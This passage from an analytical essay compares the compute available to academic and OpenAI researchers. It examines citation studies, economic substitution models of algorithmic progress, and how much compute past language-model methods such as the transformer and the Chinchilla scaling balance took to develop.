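The low and high cases would each be right only if every guess erred in the same direction, so the truth is probably closer to the middle, perhaps between 300 and 4,000. The result depends most on the number of researchers at OpenAI and the number of people who share an academic's GPUs. A better estimate of OpenAI's total would barely improve it.

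The ratio applies to a typical academic. If 500 people shared UT Austin's 5,000 GPUs and each GPU matched an H100, they would have ten each, and the central ratio would fall to about 40. Many other academics who count as AI researchers have no dedicated GPUs. The ratio also overstates what a single OpenAI researcher controls, because much of a lab's research compute goes to big projects that many people share. A junior researcher may have to compete for far fewer than 425 chips.

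The gap is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025 and may do so again in 2026. Chen and colleagues found that the median language paper's hardware rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or about 1.7-fold a year. Unless OpenAI's research staff has grown more than twice as fast as academic teams, the gap in compute per researcher has widened every year.

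Among published papers, Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry in the number of GPUs or in their combined speed. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but the large training runs behind commercial models rarely appear at conferences, and the company researchers who do publish may be the ones who work at small scale. Hao and colleagues also note that industry dominates the top of the range. Chen and colleagues found that papers with industry authors reported more powerful hardware even after adjusting for year, conference and topic.

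The finding shows at most that companies do some publishable research on academic budgets. This is useful evidence that small experiments are worth running even for people who could run bigger ones, but we can learn little from it about the work companies don't publish.

### Whether groups with more GPUs do more influential work

If compute were the main constraint on research, groups with more of it should do better work, even when all of them are small compared with OpenAI. Both studies of published papers tested this by comparing groups' GPUs with their citations.

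Hao and colleagues found a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one when they measured the GPUs' combined speed. Accepted ICLR papers used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that the difference is hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues link more compute to national funding and citations in the paper's abstract, but to national funding and acceptance rates on the project's website, *Chasing Compute*. The safest reading is that the study found a weak positive relationship.

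For each paper, Chen and colleagues took the largest set of GPUs reported and multiplied the number of chips by the peak speed of each. Only 5,360 papers gave enough detail. To analyze citations, they used the 2,194 of these published between 2020 and 2023, since newer papers have had little time to be cited.

Compute was far more concentrated than influence. In each year, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of reported GPU capability, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. About 14.5% of the papers in that fifth were among the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the rest, but groups with less hardware still produced most of the highly cited papers.

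The researchers then compared papers from the same year, conference and topic, with teams of similar size. A paper with ten times the GPU capability ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations among papers on its topic from that year, enough to move a middle-ranked paper to about the 53rd or 54th percentile. The range of uncertainty is 1.3 to 5.8 points. With a different way of ranking papers, the gain was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. Adding GPU capability to the model increased the share of citation variation it explained by less than half a percentage point.

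A variable can explain little of the variation in citations and still have a sizable effect on them. Chen and colleagues estimated that ten times the capability brings about 19% more citations using a method that dampens the influence of a few hugely cited papers, and about 61% more using the raw counts. If these estimates held for a thousandfold difference in compute, about the size of the gap between a typical academic and an OpenAI researcher, the better-equipped paper would get between 1.7 and 4.2 times as many citations. The poorly equipped paper would still get between a quarter and 60% as many as the better-equipped one, so research with little compute would not stall.

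That extrapolation goes well beyond the data. Even in 2025, only about 12% of the papers that reported a number of GPUs used nine or more. A study of such papers can compare two GPUs with eight, but it provides almost no evidence about how four compare with 100,000, and only that comparison would reveal methods that help only in very large training runs.

### What the correlations leave out

Some of the relationship between GPUs and citations probably isn't due to GPUs. Well-known groups attract both money for hardware and readers for their papers, and successful research can bring in the grants that pay for the next cluster. Chen and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience and the prominence of their institutions. Among the smaller set of papers with all this information, the gain from ten times the capability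 fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but a citation record is an imperfect measure of talent, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that GPUs cause the difference.

Other problems make GPUs look less useful than they are. Chen and colleagues measured the hardware a team reported but not how long the team used it, so a team that used eight GPUs for an afternoon looks identical to one that used eight for six months. Random error of this kind usually weakens a correlation.

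Comparing papers only within a topic also removes some of the effect of compute, because one of its main benefits may be letting researchers choose a different topic. A group that gets a large cluster might switch from sentiment analysis to pre-training and gain many readers, and the adjusted estimate would miss much of this gain.

Studies of accepted papers probably understate the benefit of compute, because they leave out rejected papers and projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips. Reviewers may accept a paper for a clever idea or for impressively large experiments. Accepted papers from poorly equipped groups are therefore likely to have better ideas than average, so they do well in citations against papers from well-equipped groups that were accepted partly for their scale.

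The number of GPUs is also a poor measure of the total compute behind a paper. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's Llama models more than any others. Someone who adapts a Llama model on four GPUs is building on a training run that used thousands, and someone who pays to query a commercial model may report no hardware. Some of the success of small groups therefore comes from the kind of spillover Erdil described.

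Better evidence would come from comparing similar groups that got different amounts of compute for reasons unrelated to their talent. The national programs could make this possible. The US system for allocating time on shared research computers sends its largest requests through competitive review. If reviewers score these requests, researchers could compare the work of teams just above and just below the cutoff over several years. This would measure the effect of extra compute on academics much more directly than citation counts do, but only for the amounts of compute that a public program can provide.

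## What economic models predict for a sector rich in labor and poor in compute

Forecasters lack a good experiment on how compute affects research, so they use economists' formulas for predicting output from labor and capital. For AI, such a formula predicts the share of progress that universities should produce, given an assumption about how well researchers can make up for missing chips. If different assumptions gave very different shares, academia's actual share would help to choose between them.

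The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, or CES:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor. The weight on compute is a, which is between 0 and 1. The parameter r, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a cost-conscious lab raises its ratio of compute to labor by 1/(1 − r) percent.

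If the price of compute halves while salaries stay the same, a lab with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and researchers would use six times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill would triple relative to its payroll. With an elasticity of 0.7, it would use only 1.6 times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill would shrink relative to payroll. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

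An elasticity of exactly 1 means that r is zero, so the formula involves dividing by zero. As r gets close to zero, though, the results get close to a simpler formula called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

The toy formula with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 was an example. Under Cobb-Douglas, adding labor always helps and output has no upper limit.

When labor and compute are complements (r is negative), adding labor can raise output only up to a limit. As labor grows, L^r shrinks toward zero and output approaches a^(1/r) × K. For a lab with K = 1, a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, the limit is about 5.7. If one unit of labor gives an output of 1, an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Forethought calculates the limit for other values of r within the range economists have estimated for other parts of the economy. It is about 2 when r is −1 and about 100 when r is −0.15.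 The limit therefore depends heavily on r, and nobody has a good measurement of r for AI research.

### Ten times the labor and a thousandth of the compute

If a company lab has compute K = 1 and labor L = 1, its output is 1 under every version of the formula. Suppose academia has ten times the labor and a thousandth of the compute. With r = −0.4 and a = 0.5, the compute term is 0.001^−0.4, or about 15.8, and the labor term is 10^−0.4, or about 0.4. Their average is 8.1, and raising that to the power 1/r, or −2.5, gives 0.005, so academia produces about half a percent of what the lab does.

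The table compares this with two other versions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of 2.58 from AI companies' spending. The Cobb-Douglas exponent of two-thirds comes from OpenAI's budget. The r of −0.4 comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for US manufacturing, which skeptics of a rapid software-driven acceleration have applied to AI.

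| | Strong substitutes | Cobb-Douglas | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 2.58 | 1 | about 0.7 |
| Weight on compute (a) | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Academia's output (lab = 1) | 3.2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Academia's output if its labor grows tenfold | 10 times higher | 2.2 times higher | 4% higher |
| Academia's output if its compute grows tenfold | 2% higher | 4.6 times higher | 9 times higher |
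| Lab's output if its labor grows 1,000-fold | 330 | 10 | 4.9 |

If labor and compute were strong substitutes, academia would be producing three times as much progress as the lab. Its actual share is tiny, which on these numbers is good evidence that the two are not strong substitutes.

The university comparison is much weaker evidence about the other two versions, Cobb-Douglas and complements, because their predictions of 2% and 0.5% are both tiny. A count of one academic model out of 95, or six with partners included, can't distinguish between them, especially since it covers models and the formula describes methods. But the two versions differ widely when labor is abundant. With a thousand times the labor, the lab speeds up tenfold under Cobb-Douglas and about fivefold under complements. With a million times the labor, it speeds up a hundredfold under Cobb-Douglas and less than sixfold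 under complements. So the university comparison helps least with abundant labor, the case that forecasters care about.

The weight on compute matters too. Under Cobb-Douglas, academia produces 10% of the lab's output if both exponents are 0.5, but only about 2% if the exponent on compute is two-thirds. An observed share of 2% could therefore mean that compute has a large exponent or that the inputs are complements, and it would be hard to tell which.

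Forethought points out that economists usually estimate r from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. In this example, academia's ratio of labor to compute is 10,000 times the lab's, and no one has tested the formula across anything like that range.

### Putting in the estimates for real universities

The round numbers above overstate academia's labor. The central estimate is that an OpenAI researcher has about 1,350 times as much compute as a typical academic. There are three possible estimates of academic labor: about 440 person-years a year on pre-training, about 1,550 on general language-model methods more loosely defined, and about 350,000 people if everyone with visible AI output counts. OpenAI is assumed to have 2,000 researchers.

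The formula has a convenient property: doubling both inputs doubles output. It is therefore enough to work out the output of one academic and multiply by the number of academics. Relative to an OpenAI researcher, the average academic would produce 33% as much under strong substitutes, 0.8% under Cobb-Douglas and 0.4% under complements. The sector's total, as a percentage of OpenAI's output, is then:

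| Academic labor counted | Strong substitutes | Cobb-Douglas | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 person-years | 7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,550 person-years | 25% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 350,000 people | 5,750% | 143% | 64% |

With the smallest count of academic labor, the models predict a modest share for academia even if labor and compute are strong substitutes. Measured against a whole industry that does four times as much research as OpenAI, 7% falls to about 2% and 25% to about 6%. A tiny share is then also weak evidence against strong substitutes, because it could mean that few academics work on the problem.

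With the largest count, 350,000 people, every version of the model predicts a large academic contribution. Even if labor and compute are complements, universities would produce nearly two-thirds as much as OpenAI. The observed contribution is smaller, presumably because most of those people work on other things.

The formula also overstates this group's research capacity because it adds up their chips. At the typical academic's allowance, 350,000 people would have about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of OpenAI's assumed research compute. Those chips are spread in small lots across different buildings, so nobody can use them together for one large experiment.

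Uncertainty about compute makes the two pessimistic versions even harder to tell apart. The ratio of compute per researcher is probably between 300 and 4,000. With 1,550 person-years of labor, Cobb-Douglas gives academia a share of 1.7% to 0.3% over that range, and complements give 1.1% to 0.1%. Because the two ranges of shares overlap, even a perfect measurement of academia's share might fit both versions.

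### Estimates from what the labs buy

Company budgets offer a more direct way to estimate the elasticity. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a lab may buy many more chips per researcher or only a few more, and the size of the increase shows how well one replaces the other. Whitfill and Wu applied this idea to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

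Two versions of the model give opposite results. The first uses labor and raw compute as inputs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labor and compute look like strong substitutes.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu reason that labs need bigger experiments as their models grow. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose relative to wages. Labs kept paying for the experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't substitute for them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero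 would mean that labor and frontier-scale experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

The second version is bleak for universities. If progress requires researchers and frontier-scale experiments in fixed proportion, a sector with a thousandth of the compute can make at most a thousandth of the progress, however many people it has. A group with four GPUs can contribute only by learning from much smaller experiments.

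The estimate near zero is fragile, though. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-scale experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it is the same for every lab and year in their data.

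Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation Whitfill and Wu estimate, so the elasticity depends on how headcounts changed when wages rose relative to chip prices. Headcounts barely changed, so the estimate was close to zero. They acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

The estimate of 2.58 has its own weaknesses. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the second result as qualitatively similar, but it implies that compute and labor are complements, if only just, rather than substitutes. The wage figures for several companies come from job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Labs may also have bought more chips because investors gave them money to scale up, in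 which case the fall in prices explains only part of the increase.

Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. They note that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer enormously. This slightly favors the version that uses frontier-scale experiments, though both could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

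Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI used a simpler method to estimate the weight on compute. A lab would presumably move money from salaries to chips if that produced more research. At the best split, the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain, so each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute's share was 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes stock awards and a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill used a value in between, about 0.67.

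Ho and Whitfill wanted to find out whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration. In recent years OpenAI's compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting these by 0.67 and 0.33 gives research inputs that grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. Each doubling of inputs therefore brought close to one doubling of efficiency, which is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But if compute stays fixed and only labor grows, the return in a Cobb-Douglas formula is only a third as large. All of their estimates then fall below the threshold, including higher ones that use counts of published papers to measure research effort.

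A budget share equals an elasticity only at the lab's present mix of people and chips, and it gives no information about r. With a weight of two-thirds, the three versions of the illustration above give academia 170% of the lab's output under strong substitutes, 2% under Cobb-Douglas and 0.3% under complements. OpenAI's 2024 budget is consistent with all three. The budget share also equals the elasticity only if the lab judged its spending well. Otherwise, it reflects what managers believed about chips and researchers, which is still useful but doesn't measure the elasticity.

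### What a fivefold cut in compute would do

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) asked whether advances in software alone could drive the very rapid progress that some forecasters expect. One reply to the essay offered a guess that with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast. The guess uses a Cobb-Douglas formula with an exponent of about 0.5 on compute, which gives a slowdown of 2.2 times. An exponent of 0.43, derived from a survey, gives a slowdown of almost exactly two times.

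The same reply put the slowdown at about 3.5 times if AI systems did all the research, because a lab with fewer chips would run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. Human researchers don't run on the lab's chips, so in this respect a university with little compute is better off than an AI workforce with little compute.

The choice of formula matters less for a fivefold cut in compute than for the much larger gap between universities and labs. For a lab that starts at K = 1 and L = 1, a fivefold cut would slow progress to 54% of its old pace if compute and labor are strong substitutes, 34% under Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of two-thirds, and 39% if they are complements. With a thousandth of the compute, progress would fall to 33%, 1% and 0.5%. Someone could therefore be right that a fivefold cut halves progress and still not know how a research group with a thousandth of the compute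 would fare.

As an inexpensive way to collect better data, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would help set the weight on compute, but the same difficulty would make them much less useful for estimating r, the substitution parameter. With equal weights, doubling labor alone raises progress by 47% under strong substitutes, 41% under Cobb-Douglas and 38% under complements, and no manager can guess that precisely. Distinguishing the three cases takes a large change in one input, such as tenfold or more.

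### Duplicated work and uneven researchers

So far the formula has treated ten researchers as ten times as useful as one, apart from any shortage of chips. In practice some of them will try the same thing at the same time. To account for this, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, follows a standard approach and raises total research output to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is 0.5, doubling research output speeds up progress by only 41%.

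The reply to Josephson applied a similar penalty of 0.5 to the number of people working in parallel. In the illustration, academia's tenfold advantage in labor would then count as about 3.2-fold. Under strong substitutes, academia's output falls from 3.2 times the lab's to about the same as the lab's. Under Cobb-Douglas it falls from 2.2% to 1.5% of the lab's, and under complements it hardly changes, so duplication matters much only when output depends mostly on labor.

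Duplicated effort, rather than a lack of compute, could also explain part of academia's shortfall. Thousands of small university groups choose their own topics, often the same fashionable ones, while a lab can assign its people to different experiments. Publication reduces duplication, since academics can read what others have already tried. Rival companies that keep their results secret probably repeat many of one another's experiments, and academics who can't see those results repeat them too. It isn't clear which sector wastes more effort.

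A formula that treats labor as a single quantity also implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do until AI systems improve. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in his calibration, so abundant effort on the easy ones doesn't make up for a shortage on the hard ones.

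That elasticity can't stand in for the one between labor and experiment compute, because Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model and includes only the compute needed to run the AI researchers. Human researchers in the model can do every task, but university researchers may not be able to. If a frontier advance requires someone who has kept a training run stable across thousands of chips, and nobody in a university has done that, then an academic workforce ten times the size of a lab's has an effective L below 10.

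### Who benefits from whose research

The formula assumes that each sector's output depends only on its own people and chips, but universities and companies use each other's work.

Academics who build on company models benefit from compute that isn't counted in academia's K, so having few chips hurts research more than academia's record suggests. The record also understates what academic labor contributed, because it leaves out university methods that companies use in their own models.

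In an invented example, the lab makes 100 units of progress, ten of which rest on published academic ideas, and academia makes two units under its own name. Academia's visible share is about 2%, but crediting it with the ideas raises its contribution to about 12%. If companies had released nothing, academia's own output might have been only half a unit. A visible share of 2% is therefore compatible with labor being quite productive and with labor achieving almost nothing by itself.

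Spillovers also affect estimates that use only company data. Ho and Whitfill note that their figures for OpenAI's inputs leave out the outside research OpenAI draws on. Academic labor and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of total inputs and, with algorithmic progress unchanged, raise the estimated return to research. Ho and Whitfill also mention that this could be offset if ideas from outside the big labs are less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of frontier models.

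### A small share and a low return are different things

The claim that labor stalls without compute is about marginal returns, meaning how much an additional researcher would add. Academia's share of progress reflects its total output, which can be small even if another researcher would add a decent amount, or large even if another would add nothing.

In the illustration, academia produces about four times as much under Cobb-Douglas as under complements. The marginal returns to labor differ much more. A 1% increase in academic researchers raises academic progress by 0.33% under Cobb-Douglas and by about 0.025% under complements. Under complements, academia with ten units of labor already produces 94% of the maximum its chips allow, so adding more people could raise output by at most about 6%.

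All three formulas also predict that an extra chip would add far more progress at a university than at a lab, because universities have so few chips for each researcher. In the illustration, it adds about 23 times as much under strong substitutes, 22 times under Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of two-thirds, and 10 times under complements. If universities acquired many more chips and gained much less than this, the likely error would be the assumption, shared by all three versions, that academic and company researchers differ only in how much compute they have.

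## How much compute past algorithmic advances needed

Whether four GPUs are enough to find a particular method depends on how many operations the experiments take and how many chips have to run at once. Economic formulas don't capture this because they treat output as rising smoothly with compute. Methods papers often report the compute used, so we can estimate how much past advances needed.

### The cost of 36 methods inside leading models

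To find out whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting compute, Barnett cataloged 36 pre-training methods from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on. These models were all among the strongest open models of their day and were described in unusual detail. A method qualified only if the developers had used it or had named it as the inspiration for something they used, so the catalog is a better guide than citations to what matters at the frontier.

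For the paper that introduced each method, Barnett estimated the total operations used to train every model, including the comparison models, and the combined peak speed of the chips. The 2017 transformer paper, for instance, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia GPU. Those chips had a combined peak speed less than a tenth that of one H100.

The compute totals run from about 2 × 10^18 operations to about 4 × 10^23. Nine of the 36 methods took almost none, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that the answer was the same. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing one method for splitting a training run across chips took the equivalent of 1,536 A100s.

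Without those nine, the number of operations used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year. The speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.8. Chips of a given speed got only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so researchers were spending more on each innovation. Hardware speed for these methods probably grew faster than the 1.7-fold a year for the median language paper, though 1.7 is within the uncertainty range.

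Barnett then considered two hypothetical limits on compute. About half of the 36 methods would still have been possible if no project could have used more operations than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible if no project could have used more than eight H100s.

The result for hardware is less solid. Only 23 of the 36 methods have a hardware figure, and 13 of those fit within eight H100s. Of the 13 methods without a figure, ten took more than 10^22 operations, enough to keep eight H100s running at full speed for two weeks. Six of those ten would take five months or more. If all ten ran on bigger clusters, the share that fits within eight H100s would drop from 57% to about 39%.

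### What four GPUs could have paid for

Eight H100s are about six times as fast as the four A100s in a typical academic project, so Barnett's limit is generous by university standards. A stricter limit uses the academic figures. Chips run well below peak speed in practice. At a third of peak, four A100s deliver about 10^21 operations in a month and about 6 × 10^21 over 161 days, the average project length in Hao and colleagues' survey.

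Ten of the 36 methods are out of reach for a different reason, since their authors tested them on the equivalent of between 16 and 1,536 A100s. Most of these methods exist to spread training over many chips. Comparing the other 26 with the academic budget gives this:

| | Published before 2023 | Published in 2023 or 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods in the catalog | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Affordable in a month on four A100s | 10 | 0 | 10 |
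| Affordable in 161 days on four A100s | 13 | 2 | 15 |

A university group would have had enough compute to develop between 28% and 42% of the methods, including the transformer and several components that nearly every language model still uses. Almost all of these methods are old, and a group with four GPUs could have developed at most two of the methods published in 2023 or later.

Barnett warns that the figures are lower bounds on the compute inventors used, because papers rarely describe failed experiments. If failures raised the true totals tenfold, only seven to nine of the 36 methods would fit the academic budget. The catalog also leaves out the earlier research each method built on and later work to confirm that the method still works in large models.

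But inventors may have needed less compute than these figures show. Researchers with a large cluster have little reason to save compute, and might train ten comparison models where two would do. Researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett's data therefore can't establish whether the steep decline after 2022 happened because new methods became harder to find on a small budget, or just because company researchers had more chips and used them.

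The catalog probably overrepresents methods that needed a lot of compute, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. For example, five of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. But the catalog leaves out methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret, and those may have needed more compute.

Barnett calculates that if the trends continue to 2028, the median method among those that need a meaningful number of operations will need 10^24, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Four A100s would take about 76 years to perform 10^24 operations. A group with so few chips would have to find a way to run the experiments with far less compute, or look for a different kind of method.

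### Methods whose value grows with the size of the run

Barnett's catalog counts a small tweak and the transformer as one method each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures a method's value by how much more compute an older method needs to match it, a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain.

The experiments began with a tiny transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most of the modern components gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Rotary encoding, a newer way of telling the model where each word sits in the text, gave 1.44, and a better way of keeping the numbers inside the model at a steady size gave 1.87. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from the switch to transformers, predicted a total gain of 21.7 over earlier networks. The actual total was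 7.9, because the improvements overlap.

Both numbers are far below the usual estimate of progress, a gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023, which came from Anson Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that tests on a tiny model miss part of the gain because some methods help more in bigger training runs.

To check, they trained transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modeling before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time, while a transformer processes all the pieces at once. In both, prediction error fell smoothly toward a floor as compute increased. Ten times the compute removed about 19% of a transformer's remaining error but only about 14% of an LSTM's, so the gap widens with scale. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute at a modest level of accuracy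 and 29 times at a better one.

They also tested a transformer with several 2017 components in place of the modern ones. Its error fell at nearly the same rate as the modern version's, so the later components seem to give about the same gain at any size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that size they calculate a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM, made up of three factors that multiply together:

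| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 |

Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide credit is by doublings. The switch to transformers and the better balance accounted for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%. Both advances are scale-dependent: their benefit grows with the size of the run.

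The 3,360 figure is extrapolated from experiments, the largest of which were four to five orders of magnitude smaller than the 2023 budget. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, holding the results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that years of tuning LSTMs might narrow the gap.

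The 88% share is more robust than the total, because the two scale-dependent advances kept a majority of the credit in those tests. MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the work, summarized the earlier version online, which put their share at 91% for a 2025-sized run. The share may even be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain from this design grows with compute, with estimates of 7 at 10^22 operations and 20 at 10^20.

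A published method therefore helps a university less than it helps a large lab. Forethought uses the earlier version's numbers to compare progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growing compute. Developers who kept increasing their compute gained a factor of 21,400, while those who stayed at 10^18 operations gained a factor of 155, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers.

### How a small test misses a large gain

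One algorithmic advance was finding a better balance between model size and training data. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that model size grow much faster than data as compute increases. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

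Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the Kaplan recipe wastes, assuming the Chinchilla result is right. The table gives the formula's results for runs of different sizes and how long each run would take on four A100s at a third of peak speed.

| Operations in the run | Gain from the Chinchilla balance | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 | 7 hours |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 3 days |
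| 10^21 | 1.9 | 4 weeks |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 9 months |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | nearly 8 years |

A group that compared the two recipes overnight would see no difference and move on. After three days it would see a 20% gain, easily mistaken for noise. A lab planning a run of 10^23 operations would waste more than six-sevenths of its compute if it relied on the overnight result.

According to Barnett's catalog, the Chinchilla paper used about 10^23 operations. That would take four A100s about eight years, while the transformer paper's computation would take them about a day. So the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the progress, took among the least compute to develop, and its benefit was visible at once. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate from the original paper's translation results that it was already 20 to 50 times more efficient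 than its rivals at that small size. Small groups can therefore discover some scale-dependent methods. They are most likely to miss methods like the Chinchilla balance between model size and training data, whose gain is close to nothing in any test they can run.

### Compute-dependent advances, and an objection

Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed a similar distinction. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or hurts at small scale but helps a lot at large scale. In their classification, the transformer, mixture-of-experts and two ways of simplifying attention (the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others) are compute-dependent. Rotary encoding, layer normalization and a faster way of running attention on GPUs are compute-independent.

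Josephson, one of the paper's co-authors, guessed in Epoch AI's newsletter that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and argued that the largest of them took a lot of compute to develop and validate. That share looks high, because the gains listed in the paper, compared by doublings, give 86% to 89%, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure.

The paper's own experiments give this classification little support. Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured each method's gain relative to a plain version of the same size:

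| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Faster attention on GPUs | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They took the improvement in the last two rows as a sign of compute-dependence. But every gain in the table moved toward 1 in the larger model, including those of the supposedly independent methods. A likely reason is that they stopped all runs after 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish learning, so differences between methods may have had less time to appear in the larger model. The gains reported for the two dependent methods at the larger size also look odd, because both methods reached a lower error than the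 plain version, which by the paper's definition should give them a gain of at least 1.

A critic on a discussion forum made the more basic objection that the experiments didn't test multi-query attention for its intended purpose. It saves memory and time when a finished model is running, so nobody should expect it to reduce training error. The critic also noted that it was the only compute-dependent method with results. The paper has since added results for sparse attention, but they have the problems described above.

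The critic also pointed out that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention with around 10^19 operations, roughly seven orders of magnitude fewer than today's frontier runs use. Barnett's estimate for the transformer is consistent with this. Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop is therefore wrong for the main examples, though later versions of these methods may have taken much bigger experiments. On this view, a small group can work on methods whose gains grow with scale if the growth is predictable enough for small experiments to show which methods will work in large runs.

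Josephson replied to a similar argument from Tom Davidson that the experiments labs call "small" have grown. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to the training of GPT-4, but it is far beyond what independent researchers can use, and it may be large enough to reveal most compute-dependent gains. If he is right, universities are at the greatest disadvantage in experiments of this intermediate size.

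### Predicting large runs from small ones

Large developers test changes on models of several sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of models with between 300 million and about 6 billion parameters, used to prepare for a target model with 23 billion. The developers test every proposed change to pre-training at each size and fit a curve to the results to see whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size. They also limit the variety of text that the small models see, to imitate the repetition in the final run. Otherwise, a change that helps only when fresh data is plentiful could improve the small models but not the final one.

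A university could train the smallest models on such a ladder. Training a 300-million-parameter model on 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla paper recommended, takes four A100s about seven hours. At the same ratio, a 6-billion-parameter model takes those GPUs about four months, which is too long to test many ideas at that size.

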